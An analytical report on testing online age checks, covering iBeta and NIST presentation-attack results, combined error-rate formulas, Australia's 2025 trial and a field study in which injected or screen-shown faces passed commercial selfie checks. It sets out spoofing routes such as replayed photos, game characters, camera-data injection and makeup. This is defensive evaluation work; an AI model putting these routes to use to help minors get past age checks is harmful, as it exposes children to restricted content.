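iBeta tests at three levels of difficulty. The table combines the current limits in iBeta's *ISO 30107-3 Presentation Attack Detection Confirmation Letters* with examples of instruments from the 2022 document for the first two levels.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical instruments | Photographs, paper masks, videos on a screen | Resin, latex or silicone masks, 3D animation | Hyper-realistic masks in specially prepared surroundings |
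| Material cost per type | Up to $30 | Up to $300 | No stated limit |
| Time per type | 8 hours | 2 to 4 days | 7 days |
| Tester's experience | None | At least 1 similar test | At least 10 similar tests and 16 hours of research |
| Attacks accepted, at most | 0% | 1% | 5% |
| Bona fide presentations rejected, at most | 15% | 15% | 10% |

The laboratory, not the client, chooses the attacks. If a product requires a smile or a head turn, the testers adapt their attacks to provide it. They work from high-quality photographs, videos or casts of willing volunteers, which makes the test stricter than one that relies on pictures an impostor could find. This matters less for age checks, because an attacker can use a good picture of any adult.

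*Iris ID PAD Level 1 Confirmation Letter* (Borgstrom, 2025) reports 900 attacks in July 2025, none of them successful. *Iris ID PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter* (Borgstrom, 2025), about the same product line, reports 750 more in November and December, 150 with each of five types, and none of these succeeded either. The testers alternated one live face with three attacks, which gave 50 live presentations for every 150 attacks. Both letters leave the BPCER to a separate final report, so a reader knows only that it was within the laboratory's limit of 15%. The software was at version 2.4.2 in the first test and 2.5.3 in the second, so neither version has a letter for both levels.

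The 1% allowance at Level 2 can be read as permitting one success in 150 attempts for each type of attack, or seven across all 750 attempts. If all seven came from one type, that type's APCER would be 4.7%, so a buyer should ask for the results by type even when a product has passed.

Higher levels use harder attacks but allow more of them to succeed, so a Level 3 pass does not by itself show that a product stops every cheap picture. iBeta required products to complete Level 1 before attempting Level 2, which partly addresses this, although the software may change between tests. Level 3 letters are still uncommon, and iBeta's list had only three by mid-July 2026, including one for Yoti's liveness product.

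### Why "ISO compliant" is not a pass mark

iBeta set the limits in the table. ISO/IEC 30107-3 specifies how to test and what to report, but it sets no maximum for either error rate. A laboratory could report that a detector accepts 40% of masks and still comply with the standard.

Other programmes set different limits. In 2022, the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops standards for signing in without passwords, allowed attacks to succeed in up to 15% of attempts at its first level and 7% at its second. It counted an attack as successful only if the system matched it to an enrolled person, so these percentages are of little use for assessing age checks.

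iBeta's limit on wrongful rejections has changed too. At first there was none, then the laboratory set it at 20% and later reduced it to 15% for the first two levels. An older letter may therefore belong to a product that rejected a larger share of honest people than a new one could.

The word "certified" adds to the confusion. iBeta used it until a NIST accreditation audit in March 2019 and now explains that conformity with the standard does not mean the product is certified. Yet iBeta promises "robust certification" in the announcement of its Level 3 test. BixeLab, another testing laboratory, warns in Biometric Update's *Level 3 biometric PAD tests are spiking BixeLab offers guidance on interpretation* that people often compare or summarise results without considering the test conditions. A useful claim would include the laboratory, the level, the software version and device, the APCER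 for each type of attack, and the BPCER.

### NIST's evaluation of 82 algorithms

Ngan and colleagues conducted the largest public comparison of PAD software. In January and February 2023, 45 developers submitted 82 prototype algorithms, which NIST ran on its own computers. The developers never saw the test images, about 20,000 of attacks and 21,000 of bona fide faces. The algorithms received only colour images or video, so the evaluation did not cover prompted movements, coloured light, depth sensors or injection attacks.

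NIST used nine types of attack but described only those that several developers could detect well. It kept the others secret so that developers could not tune their software to them. All 82 algorithms tried to detect impersonation. With thresholds set to reject 1% of bona fide images, the shares of attacks accepted were:

| Type of attack | Images | Best algorithm | Tenth best |
|---|---|---|---|
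| Print or replay, with edges and hands in view | 1,417 | 0% | 0.8% |
| The same, zoomed in to hide edges and hands | 1,417 | 0.5% | 6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0% | 6% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 4,573 | 1.2% | 42% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 1,119 | 7% | 47% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 619 | 13% | 59% |

Different developers had the best algorithm for different attacks, so no single product achieved all the results in the third column. Most algorithms did far worse. For type 1, half of them accepted at least about 90% of the attacks.

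The silicone result is encouraging, but it is based on only 207 images, and NIST's "0 ± 0" for the best algorithm understates the uncertainty. Ngan and colleagues calculated the margins of error by repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed scores, so if those scores contain no misses, none of the new samples will either. The formula used above gives an upper limit of 1.4% for the miss rate, or more if many images show the same mask.

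Zooming in, which has much the same effect as the crop in a selfie check, made every algorithm less accurate at detecting prints and replays.

These results look much worse than those in a typical laboratory letter, partly because the thresholds differ. NIST allowed a detector to reject 1% of bona fide images, whereas a product can pass iBeta's first two levels while rejecting up to 15%. With the higher limit, a vendor can set a stricter threshold and stop more attacks. The secret attack types probably also contributed.

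Ngan and colleagues added up the scores of four good algorithms, which reduced the APCER from 7% to 0.4% for type 1, but only from 13% to 10% for type 4. They chose the four after seeing how well each did on these images, which probably makes the combination look better than it is. The combination would also be slow, taking about 11 seconds per image if the four ran one after another on a NIST server.

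NIST does not appear to have published a second round. The closest update is the 2026 Homeland Security test, in which only one of twelve passive systems accepted few enough attacks. According to Biometric Update, eight of the twelve kept wrongful rejections within the department's limits, so vendors may have set their thresholds to avoid rejecting honest users. One active system stopped every attack but exceeded the 5% limit on wrongful rejections by one percentage point.

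### Errors by sex, skin tone and hairstyle

An overall BPCER can be low even when the rate for a small group is high. If one group makes up 90% of users and a detector rejects 2% of them, but it rejects 20% of the remaining users, its overall BPCER is 3.8%, within a 15% limit.

Ngan and colleagues compared six groups (white, Black and Asian men and women). They set each algorithm to reject 3% of white men and measured the BPCER for the other groups. The differences varied between algorithms, and no group was consistently worse off. The smallest group, Asian men, had only 665 images, so a measured rate of 3% would have a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points. Race is also only a rough substitute for skin tone.

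An individual detector's error rates can still differ widely between groups. *Security and Privacy Product Inclusion* (2024) reports that when a detector's APCER is between 0.5% and 1%, its BPCER can differ by up to 6% between men and women and by up to 30% between people with and without a fringe. Hair over the forehead may therefore affect BPCER more than sex does, and a laboratory that balanced its volunteers only by sex and race could miss this effect.

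*Race Bias Analysis of Bona Fide Errors in face anti-spoofing* (2022) calls the literature on the subject sparse and mentions a competition that tested detectors across ethnic groups. It also describes a vendor's study, carried out by BixeLab, that aimed to keep the BPCER below a set limit in every demographic group. This target is useful because it protects the worst-off group, but it still allows large differences between groups below the limit.

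### Children

There is far less evidence on children. Ngan and colleagues give no results by age, and there seems to be no published BPCER for people under 18. Nobody therefore knows how much the shortage of children in PAD training data affects real 13-year-olds.

Measuring the rate properly would take many volunteers. If a detector rejected none of 150 children, its BPCER for the group as a whole could be put below about 2%. To show the same for each combination of age (13 to 17, in single years), sex and three ranges of skin tone, a study would need 5 × 2 × 3 × 150 = 4,500 children. *Young Labeled Faces in the Wild (YLFW)* (2023) describes an existing collection, made for face recognition, with about 3,500 images of 1,000 people aged 2 to 18.

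Such datasets are rare for good reasons. Parents have to consent on behalf of young children, who may object when they are older, and by then other laboratories may hold copies that nobody can retrieve. Someone could also misuse the pictures, for example to make deepfakes. Testing attacks adds another problem, because a researcher who asks 14-year-olds to try to pass as adults may be teaching them how to do it.

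Researchers have therefore used substitutes, mostly photographs that were already public. *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations*, the study of drawn stubble, used 500 under-age and 500 older faces from each of three public collections. The ages in such collections are often imprecise. FairFace, one of the three, puts everyone from 10 to 19 in a single group, which cannot be split at a threshold of 13. The researchers therefore compared children aged 3 to 9 with adults aged 20 to 29, leaving out the ages at which mistakes are most likely. The children in public photographs, or their parents, may also never have agreed to this use.

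Photographs and computer-generated images of children cannot replace live children in measuring a PAD system's BPCER, because a good detector ought to reject them. Testers can still replay a public photograph of a child to measure how often the detector accepts it, which is relevant to adults who pose as children.

A laboratory can measure a BPCER without building a dataset of images, because the calculation needs only the detector's verdicts. With the consent of parents and children, it could run the detector on a phone, record each verdict with the child's age, sex and skin tone, and delete the picture immediately. Developers would learn how often their products reject real children, though they would get no training images.

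## Testing attack detection together with age accuracy

Published tests usually measure either attack detection or age accuracy, not both. A laboratory that shows 150 printed photographs to a PAD product does not record what ages an estimator would return for them, and NIST's evaluation of age estimators includes no attacks. A service that has both results still can't tell how many minors its complete check lets through, because that also depends on how many of them attack it and which methods they use. Australia's government-funded 2025 trial covered both attack detection and age accuracy, but published detailed figures only for age accuracy.

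### Combining the error rates

Among the minors who try a check, let a be the share who present an attack. The others show their own faces. The share of all these minors who pass is

under-age pass rate = (1 − a)(1 − b)f + a × m × q

where

- b is the share of bona fide presentations that PAD wrongly rejects (the BPCER);
- f is the age false positive rate, the share of minors showing their own faces whom the estimator judges old enough;
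- m is the share of attacks that PAD misses (the APCER);
- q is the chance that the face in a missed attack meets the age rule.

This example uses a = 0.20, b = 0.02, f = 0.02, m = 0.05 and q = 0.98. These values are invented, but a good product might plausibly achieve the error rates. Minors showing their own faces contribute 0.80 × 0.98 × 0.02 = 1.57%, and attackers contribute 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.98%. The second row below changes only f, to the Australian trial's rate for 12-year-olds at a threshold of 13.

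| Age false positive rate | Pass with their own face | Pass with an attack | Total | Share of passes due to attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.57% | 0.98% | 2.5% | 38% |
| 62.9% | 49.3% | 0.98% | 50% | 2% |

The PAD product is equally good in both rows. Halving its misses would reduce the total by about half a percentage point in each, which is a fifth of the passes in the first row and a hundredth in the second. A service with the second estimator should improve its age accuracy before spending on better PAD.

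However, the attack share a will change with the accuracy of the age estimator. Few 12-year-olds need a picture of an adult when the estimator usually accepts their own faces, but more will have a reason to try one if the service makes the estimator more accurate. A test should therefore report results for several values of a.

Under this formula, PAD can also lower the under-age pass rate by wrongly rejecting live faces. A detector that rejected half of all live faces would nearly halve the number of minors who pass with their own faces, but it would also turn away half the adults. The under-age pass rate therefore needs to be reported with the share of adults who fail the first check. If PAD wrongly rejects 2% of adults and the age rule stops 8.2% of the rest, that share is 1 − 0.98 × 0.918 = 10%.

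Finally, the formula covers only the selfie check. If 5% of the minors who fail that check then pass the fallback, for example by using a parent's credit card, the total in the first row rises from 2.5% to 7.4%.

### Why separate tests can mislead

Multiplying m by q gives the attack success rate, the share of attacks that pass PAD and obtain the age decision the attacker wants, which is 4.9% in the example. The result is correct only if q is the rate among attacks that PAD misses, but a separate age test would normally measure q on all attacks.

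Suppose a tester has 200 pictures of adults, half sharp and half blurred. PAD catches every sharp picture and misses 10 of the blurred ones, so m is 5%. The age estimator judges all the sharp faces old enough but only 60% of the blurred ones, or 80% overall. Multiplying the separate results gives an estimate of 0.05 × 0.80 × 200 = 8 successful attacks. In the complete check there would be 6, because only blurred pictures reach the age decision. With other pictures, the estimate could be too low.

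Different attacks can also fail at different stages. A picture on a second phone has a small m and a large q, while makeup has a large m, because the wearer is alive, and usually a much smaller q. If PAD accepts 98% of minors in ageing makeup and 10% of those then receive a high enough age estimate, the attack success rate is 9.8%, twice that of the picture. A PAD test alone would suggest that makeup almost always succeeds, and an age test without makeup would miss the attack. Some of these minors would also have passed without makeup, so testers need their bare-faced results to measure the makeup's effect.

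### Several attempts

Many services let visitors try again. If each attack has a 4.9% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.049)⁵ = 22%. Attempts with the same picture are unlikely to be independent, because a detector that rejects the picture once will probably reject it again. The real figure lies between 4.9% and 22%, and is closer to 22% if the attacker changes the attack each time.

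Retries also help some minors who show their own faces. Hanaoka and colleagues ran age estimators on 1,991 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, most of them taken a day apart. Kalina posed the same way each time, but his estimated age changed from one day to the next by an average of 0.95 to 3.1 years, depending on the algorithm. Suppose a 17-year-old's estimates vary around 23, with an average change of 1.5 years between photographs. If the variation is random and follows a bell curve, one photograph has about a 7% chance of producing an estimate of at least 25, and the chance that at least one of five does is about 29%. A minor whose estimates vary around 19 would have almost no chance, even with many attempts.

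A service could average the estimates from all of a visitor's attempts, which would remove most of this advantage. Averaging does not help when a visitor presents an older person's face, because every estimate is then high. Only limiting attempts or improving PAD helps against that attack. NIST's age results do not measure the effect of retries in practice, because the evaluation excludes interactive sessions in which people present themselves to a camera again.

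### What a buffer can and cannot stop

As the ageing filter example showed, a buffer can stop an attack that adds only a few years to the estimated age, but not one that uses a borrowed face, because the visitor's own age then no longer affects the estimate. Suppose a minor shows the camera a picture of a 40-year-old, and the estimator's errors at that age average zero and have a standard deviation of 4 years. The table combines this assumption with the false positive rates of the NIST algorithm used earlier to illustrate buffers. The other values come from the first example.

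| Estimate required | Minors passing with their own face, before PAD | Pictures of a 40-year-old judged old enough | Under-age pass rate | Share of passes due to attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 6.9% | over 99.9% | 6.4% | 16% |
| 25 | 2.9% | over 99.9% | 3.3% | 31% |
| 28 | 1.1% | 99.9% | 1.9% | 54% |
| 31 | 0.3% | 98.8% | 1.2% | 81% |

Raising the requirement from 22 to 31 stops nearly all the minors who show their own faces but hardly any of the pictures. The pass rate approaches a floor of about 1%, set by the attack share and the APCER, while the share of adults sent to the fallback rises from 4.7% to 19.9%. Beyond a certain point, a larger buffer sends many more adults to the fallback but stops few additional minors. A service can find that point only if it knows its attack success rate.

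### NIST's evaluation of age estimators

NIST has the largest public body of evidence on f. Hanaoka (2025), in *FATE*, gives the sizes of the four main photograph collections, and NIST (2026) describes their quality:

| Collection | Photographs | People | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa applications in Mexico | 6.2 million | 5.7 million | Small images, mostly taken live |
| Border crossings | 2.7 million | 0.6 million | Webcam images, often at an angle or badly lit |
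| Police mugshots | 1.5 million | 1.5 million | Fairly standard poses |
| Immigration applications | 1.1 million | 0.8 million | Plain background, glasses removed |

Besides the mean absolute error, NIST publishes the median error, the share of estimates within a given number of years, and false positive and false negative rates at different challenge ages. A false negative is an adult whose estimated age is below the challenge age. A Gini coefficient summarises how much the error rates differ between groups of people.

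For the overall risk to minors, Hanaoka and colleagues propose a measure called ineffectiveness:

ineffectiveness = Σ wᵢpᵢFPRᵢ / Σ wᵢpᵢ

Here wᵢ is the share of the population aged i, pᵢ is the likelihood that someone of that age would try to defeat the system, and FPRᵢ is the false positive rate at that age. The formula therefore accounts for minors who want to get past the check, but FPRᵢ covers only those who show their own faces. Replacing it with the under-age pass rate at each age would make the formula account for attacks as well.

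That replacement would matter most for the youngest. In the August 2025 edition, the algorithm with the lowest rates passed 0.1% of 14-year-olds and 1.9% of 17-year-olds at a challenge age of 25. A picture of a 40-year-old works equally well for both ages. With the attack values used above, 1.1% of the 14-year-olds would pass, 93% of them through an attack. Of the 17-year-olds, 2.5% would pass, 40% of them this way.

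The best algorithms have improved slowly. The lowest false positive rate at a challenge age of 25 was 2.4%, plus or minus 1.1 percentage points, in October 2024 (Biometric Update, *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation*). By 15 May 2026 it was 1.7%, plus or minus 1.0 (Biometric Update). These margins overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. The 2024 figure matches the leading algorithm's rate for 17-year-olds in NIST's tables, which suggests that both of Biometric Update's figures are for 17-year-olds. The choice of product makes a much larger difference. Among the 33 algorithms in the August 2025 edition, the rate for 17-year-olds ranged from 1.9% to 52%, with a median of 7.8%.

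No algorithm is best at everything. At a challenge age of 25, one passed 0.3% of minors, weighted by age, and sent 14% of adults to the fallback, while another passed 12.8% of minors and sent 3.6% of adults to the fallback. A third had a mean absolute error of 2.8 years on mugshots and 10.5 years on visa photographs of people aged 18 to 24. Singal (2026) likewise reports in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* that rankings change with the ages that matter most, the demographic mix, the image resolution and the threshold.

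The Age Verification Providers Association values the rankings but objects that the test photographs differ in quality from those its members use, as Biometric Update's *Latest NIST age estimation test shows gains by Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Yoti* reports. The objection is fair, since the border photographs average only 38 pixels between the eyes and a phone can record many more. But age may be no easier to estimate from a high-resolution selfie taken in a dark bedroom, so the objection does not show that products are more accurate in use than in the test.

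The larger gap is that NIST's evaluation doesn't include attacks. The visa collection has some photographs of printed photographs, but these presumably show the applicants themselves, and NIST counts them as ordinary visa images. Hanaoka said in her presentation that PAD was outside the evaluation's scope, but that it is usually required in operation and is coupled to the age estimator. Because of that coupling, a PAD certificate and a NIST ranking are not enough to show how well the two components work together.

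### Australia's 2025 trial

The Australian government commissioned a trial of age checks from the Age Check Certification Scheme, a British certification body. *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025) reports the results on age estimation. Testers recruited school students and "mystery shoppers". The results are especially useful because live teenagers used the products, whereas NIST works from stored photographs.

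Seven providers' products classified 12-year-olds as 13 or over in 62.9% of 1,315 tests. At a threshold of 16, six providers' products passed 15-year-olds in 73.3% of 374 tests. The table gives the share of tests in which users of each age passed. The figure for under-13s at the threshold of 13 combines the results for ages 10, 11 and 12.

| True age | Passed at a threshold of 13 | Passed at a threshold of 16 |
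|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | 58.9% | 25.2% |
| 13 | 76.4% | 38.3% |
| 14 | 89.7% | 59.4% |
| 15 | 94.0% | 73.3% |
| 16 | 98.7% | 86.1% |
| 17 | 98.7% | 91.3% |

An estimator with no tendency to guess high or low would pass somewhat under half of 12-year-olds at a threshold of 13, because they are on average only about six months short of 13, while the products' estimates at that age were off by an average of 2.6 years. The 62.9% pass rate therefore suggests that the products tended to overestimate. The figures for the threshold of 16 also leave out two providers because their consistently poor performance would have "unfairly" skewed the average, although a buyer choosing among all the products would want to know about them.

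In response to the high pass rates, the trial report calls it a "fundamental misunderstanding" to expect age estimation to enforce an exact age without a margin of error or a buffer. The report is right about the technology, and the table should not be read as the performance of a service with a well-chosen buffer. But its claim that a threshold of 13 "reliably" rejects 11- and 12-year-olds is contradicted by its own results, in which 46.9% of tests on 11-year-olds ended in a pass.

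The results also don't support the buffer the paper recommends. With the threshold set at 13, the products accepted more than 95% of people only from the age of 16, and the paper concludes that a service for over-13s should require an estimated age of 16. But the acceptance rate of people who are old enough at a threshold of 13 doesn't show how many younger children a higher threshold would stop, or how many eligible teenagers it would exclude. The second column of results gives a rough idea of both, although the set of providers differs. About a quarter of under-13s would still pass, and about 62% of 13-year-olds, who are entitled to use the service, would fail.

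### How the trial tested spoofing

The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part B* (2025) describes the trial's methods. The criteria included resistance to presentation attacks, and the list of standards included ISO/IEC 30107. Providers first described their products in structured statements, and the claims in those statements guided the tests. This is a reasonable way to check whether a product does what its maker promises, but it is less likely to expose an attack that the maker has not thought of.

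The section of Part D on spoofing mostly describes defences, such as liveness tests, texture analysis, and depth and movement checks. It also mentions certificates that some providers had obtained from other laboratories. A case study reports that one product passed a test with spoof images or pre-recorded selfies, but it doesn't give the number of attempts, so nobody can calculate how high the attacks' true success rate might be. The section gives no attack success rate and no APCER for any type of attack.

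The document's table of defences also appears to contain mistakes. It describes one product as gesture-based and therefore safe from facial spoofing, but elsewhere the document describes that product as facial age estimation. The liveness detection entry for the product that passed the spoofing test is "Not specifically stated". Another product's basic version had no defences against spoofing or injection, so a service using it would have to add its own.

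The trial's conclusion that the products showed "robust resilience to known presentation threats" is therefore stronger than the published evidence supports. The authors acknowledge that no biometric system can resist every attack. They expect Project DefAI to help produce standard tests, but the trade association's report from that project is confidential.

The Age Check Certification Scheme also sells certification to the industry it was assessing. Five of Part D's six examples of how providers manage information security list an audit or certificate from the scheme. The safeguards described in Part B include an ethics committee and accreditation under a standard meant to ensure impartiality. These deserve some weight, and the scheme did publish age results that were unflattering to the industry. But publishing the attack results in the same detail would have done more to address doubts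 about the conclusion on spoofing.

### What standards and regulators require

The documents that govern age checks treat circumvention as something to prevent, but they differ in how precisely they define success.

ISO/IEC 27566-1, the framework standard for international age assurance, treats a detected attack as a reason to doubt the age result. According to Part D, it also requires systems to express their uncertainty and adapt their outputs to it. McConvey (2026), in *Part 3 of international age assurance systems, covering analysis, now in public draft*, reports that a later part of the standard, on comparing systems, was in public draft in September 2026. A combined measure of age errors and attacks would fit well in that part.

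IEEE 2089.1, a standard for online age verification, is more practical. Part B describes it as a source of implementation guidelines and metrics.

Regulators mostly describe the result they want, as in Ofcom's instruction, described earlier, to counter easily accessible circumvention methods. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors online list robustness among the qualities of a suitable age-check method, and a method that minors can easily circumvent does not count as robust enough. Australia's eSafety Commissioner, who enforces the minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, expects platforms to take reasonable steps, including against circumvention.

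Certification comes closest to setting a fixed minimum. Part D mentions a 95% accuracy threshold, but the threshold applies to accepting people who are old enough, so a product could meet it and still admit many minors. The PAD and CEN/TS 18099 tests described earlier limit how many attacks can succeed, but each covers only one defence.

Some minimum requirements for robustness therefore exist, but there seems to be no maximum attack success rate for a complete age check. IEEE 2089.1 is the most likely exception, because the Australian documents mention its metrics but don't specify whether any of them covers successful attacks.

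There is a case for setting separate legal limits on successful attacks for each type of attack and each use, rather than a single maximum. NIST sets no minimum accuracy because applications have different requirements, and a pornography site and a chat room for teenagers likewise face different attackers. A Limit of, say, 5% would also mean little if the rule didn't specify the attacks, because a tester could meet it by using poor prints. Without any limit, a service can call its check robust and a regulator has no agreed way to test the claim.

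### A combined test

No published protocol appears to measure age errors and attack success together. The evidence above supports one along these lines:

1. Fix the complete configuration: the versions of the PAD software and the age estimator, the type of device, the age rule, the number of attempts and the fallback. A change to any of these can change the result.
2. Have people of known age use the check with their own faces. Hanaoka and colleagues recommend numbers of boys and girls at each age that reflect the real users. If that leaves too few 13-year-olds to measure, test more of them and weight the results afterwards. Measuring a false positive rate of 2% to within one percentage point takes about 750 minors at each age.
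3. Run each type of attack through the complete check. Record both the PAD verdict and the estimated age, even when PAD rejects the attack, so that anyone can see whether the attacks it misses are also the ones that look old enough.
4. Follow the service's own rules on retries, and count how many people succeed within the permitted number of attempts as well as how many attempts succeed.
5. Put everyone who fails through the fallback, and record who gets in.

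The third step does not require minors in most cases. With a print or a replay, the estimator analyses the face in the picture, so an adult volunteer can hold it up. Makeup is harder to test without minors because the result depends on the wearer's own face. A laboratory could test 18- to 20-year-olds with and without makeup, measure how much their age estimates change, and treat the result as a rough guide to 16- and 17-year-olds. For a service that excludes adults, the tester would use attacks meant to make adults appear younger and count how often an adult gets an estimate below the limit.

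The published results should include the pass rate for minors at each age, the attack success rate for each type of attack with its margin of error, and the share of adults whom the check refuses or sends to the fallback. Readers could then calculate the under-age pass rate using their own assumptions about how many minors attack. If attacks succeed 4.9% of the time and the other values are the same as in the first example, that rate is 2.1% when 5% of minors attack and 3.4% when half do.

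## What tests of services in use and reported incidents show

In June 2026, researchers at the Politecnico di Milano published *X-rated Compliance Theater*, the closest thing to an independent attack test of age checks in use. They report that at least one method got past each of the ten selfie checks they tried. Press reports of teenagers getting past such checks are much harder to verify. Surveys suggest that minors avoid face checks more often than they fool them.

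### Ten providers

The Milan researchers examined 154 popular adult websites in Italy, Germany, France and the UK. Selfie age estimation was the most common method in every country. In the UK, 60 of the 69 sites with an age check offered it. Ten of the fifteen companies that supplied the checks estimated age from a selfie. The study gives these companies code names.

The researchers first completed each check honestly to learn how it normally worked. They then tried to pass it with photographs, recordings, and generated or altered faces, which they presented on a screen and also injected in two ways.

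| Route | Providers that accepted at least one attack |
|---|---|
| Presentation on a screen | 5 of 10 |
| Replaced camera data, first form | 9 of 10 |
| Replaced camera data, second form | 7 of 10 |

None of the ten providers resisted everything, and three accepted every kind of material by every route. Still photographs and video game characters worked least often, each against four providers. The other kinds of material each worked against seven to nine.

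### Lessons for defenders

Five providers rejected everything shown on a screen, but all five accepted at least one injected image or video. Of the five others that failed the screen test, three showed no sign of detecting screens, and two caught only some of the material. The result therefore depends as much on how many services use working PAD as on how good PAD can be.

Some providers asked for the same movement or expression every time, and recordings got past their checks. The researchers also suspect that one check did not properly verify whether the face stayed consistent as it moved.

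Two providers used random coloured light. This stopped recordings under one form of injection, but both checks failed under the other, where the researchers had complete control of the live video. A service also needs to verify that the video came from the camera, because coloured light can only show that the video responds to the current session.

Limiting retries should also make attacks harder. The researchers usually had to find a combination of route and material that a particular provider missed, and a visitor with only two or three attempts can test few combinations. The limit helps less once somebody shares a combination that works.

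### Why five out of ten is not a success rate

The researchers allowed three attempts with each kind of material on each route, and counted a success if any of the three passed. The published results cover six kinds of material, so a provider faced up to 18 attempts on a screen and failed if one succeeded. With independent attempts that each had a 5% chance, a provider would fail this test 60% of the time:

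1 − 0.95¹⁸ = 60%

If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 18 attempts would be 17%. A provider that stopped all 18 could still have a true attack success rate as high as 15%, by the same 95% calculation used earlier for laboratory tests. Chance could explain some of the providers' failures, but not those of the three that accepted every attempt.

The testers were also unlike most minors, because they were security researchers who had already passed the checks honestly. This matters most for the face filters they tried. When an adult passes with an ageing filter, the check has failed to detect the filter, but this doesn't show that the same filter would make a 14-year-old look old enough.

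*X-rated Compliance Theater* describes attacks using screens and filters as realistic for a motivated minor, and injection attacks as more likely to come from technically skilled people or sellers of ready-made bypasses. If that is right, the screen result is the most relevant one for a typical 15-year-old. Yoti's chief executive would presumably disagree, since he thinks any digitally literate teenager can work out a simple injection attack.

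The study did not measure how often each check rejects honest visitors, so the providers that resisted more attacks may simply be stricter. The researchers chose the sites from traffic figures for November 2025, and they warn that websites often switch providers or add defences, so the services may have changed since.

### Game characters in the UK, July 2025

In July 2025, as British services were introducing age checks to meet new legal duties, the press reported that people had passed the checks on two social platforms by showing the camera a realistic video game character. This is the best supported of the three incidents described here because the industry's own trade association told Ofcom it knew of cases involving game characters.

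The association added that such attacks usually succeed only where a service has disabled or weakened important safeguards. Biometric Update's *Increasing adoption forces facial age estimation to retread familiar debates* says that liveness detection can usually prevent them, and criticises press coverage for leaving this out. Neither source establishes whether the two platforms had liveness detection on at the time.

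The Milan test makes the association's explanation less reassuring. If game characters get through only where someone has weakened the safeguards, then four of the ten providers had weakened safeguards on at least one route. Poor configuration would then be common, and visitors cannot tell which services have it.

### A parent's photograph in Australia, December 2025

Shortly before Australia began enforcing its minimum age of 16 for social media, a 13-year-old told the BBC that she had passed a platform's face check with a photo of her mother. She said she had also heard of someone using a photo of a celebrity. Biometric Update's *Facial age estimation spoof, VPN bypass claims called into question* reports that the BBC did not share the details with the platform or its supplier, k-ID, before publishing, and that the BBC's article does not say whether it confirmed her account.

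When k-ID learned the details, it called the story "extremely improbable" because its PAD can recognise still images. The age estimation company Privately, whose software k-ID uses, told Biometric Update that it applies active and passive liveness checks. The companies therefore say that PAD was in use, whereas nobody has established whether it was in the British case. Yoti's chief executive pointed out that the first level of iBeta's laboratory test requires a product to stop every photograph.

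The girl's account could be true even if the system passed its laboratory test. An attack that succeeds once in 200 attempts would probably fail for any one teenager, but if 100,000 tried it, about 500 would get through, and reporters would mostly hear from those. She might also have passed without the photograph. In the Australian government's trial, 13-year-olds who showed their own faces passed at a threshold of 16 in 38% of tests. To establish that the photograph made the difference, someone would have had to record the session or repeat it with and without the photograph.

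The Guardian reported that a 15-year-old passed an age estimate on the same platform. The same caution applies here, as this could well have been an ordinary age false positive: in the trial, products passed 15-year-olds in 73% of tests at that threshold.

### A drawn moustache, 2026

The third story comes from *The Online Safety Act*, a study by the British online safety organisation Internet Matters. The study combined a survey with seven focus groups, three of them with parents. The mother of a 12-year-old said that she had caught her son drawing a moustache on his face with an eyebrow pencil, and that the check "verified him as 15 years old". Euronews (2026) and other outlets repeated the story.

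The evidence about drawn facial hair is one parent's recollection, which doesn't identify the platform or establish whether PAD was running. Internet Matters' summary mentions drawn facial hair alongside the finding that 32% of children have bypassed age checks, so readers could think the survey measured this method. The Age Verification Providers Association's *Response to Internet Matters report* says Internet Matters confirmed that such mentions came only from the focus groups.

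The association's claim that credible liveness detection should stop a drawn moustache is less convincing. A liveness test should pass a boy who shows his own face with a moustache drawn on it, just as it should pass someone wearing makeup. The claim makes sense for game characters, which the association discusses in the same sentence.

The boy might also have passed without the moustache. An estimate of 15 for a 12-year-old is three years too high, and the products in the Australian trial were off by 2.6 years on average at that age. In the simulated test described earlier, drawn moustaches pushed almost as many children's estimates below 13 as above it.

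### Checks without liveness detection

Regulators have found services with no liveness checks. Ofcom fined the operator of a group of pornography sites £1 million. *Lessons in online safety*, a review by the law firm Slaughter and May, says the sites accepted an uploaded photograph of an adult, a method Ofcom found too easy for children to circumvent. In Biometric Update's *Age verification without liveness nets Belize porn site operator 1m Ofcom fine*, an Ofcom director confirms that the system had no liveness checks.

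Two of four dating services that Ofcom examined had no liveness detection in late 2025, and more than one of the four estimated age without a buffer. About 12% of 15- to 17-year-old internet users visited at least one of the three most popular dating apps in December 2025, the same share as in May, before the duties began. These visitors spent between one and four hours on an app that month, depending on the app, so some of them had probably gained access.

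These figures don't show how underage users got in. Some may have used a picture, but without a buffer many 17-year-olds would pass with their own faces. The December sample had only 118 teenagers, too few to detect a modest fall. All four services have since begun to improve their checks, for example by adding liveness detection or a challenge age.

### How minors say they get past age checks

No survey appears to have measured how many minors have fooled a face check. The closest figure comes from Ofcom, which asked children about getting around checks that require a credit card, a photo ID or a face scan. Among those aged 13 to 17, 16% said they knew how to do it and 5% said they had done it in the past year. The 5% includes children who used borrowed cards or documents, so the share who reported defeating a face scan is at most 5% and probably lower.

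The table compares that figure with those for other methods. The first four rows come from the Internet Matters survey of 1,270 children, as reported by the Age Verification Providers Association.

| Method | Share of children | Ages |
|---|---|---|
| False date of birth | 13% | 9 to 16 |
| Someone else's login | 9% | 9 to 16 |
| Someone else's device | 8% | 9 to 16 |
| VPN, to get around an age check | 7% | 9 to 16 |
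| VPN, to reach age-restricted content or features, past six months | 5% | 11 to 17 |
| Any way around a card, document or face check, past year | 5% | 13 to 17 |

A VPN (virtual private network) can make a visitor appear to be in another country, where the site may not ask for a check. The Age Verification Providers Association describes the 7% as a share of all children, while Ofcom describes it as a share of those who had bypassed a check, which would be about 2% of all children. The association's reading fits the survey's total of 32% better, since the four methods add up to 37% and some children will have used more than one.

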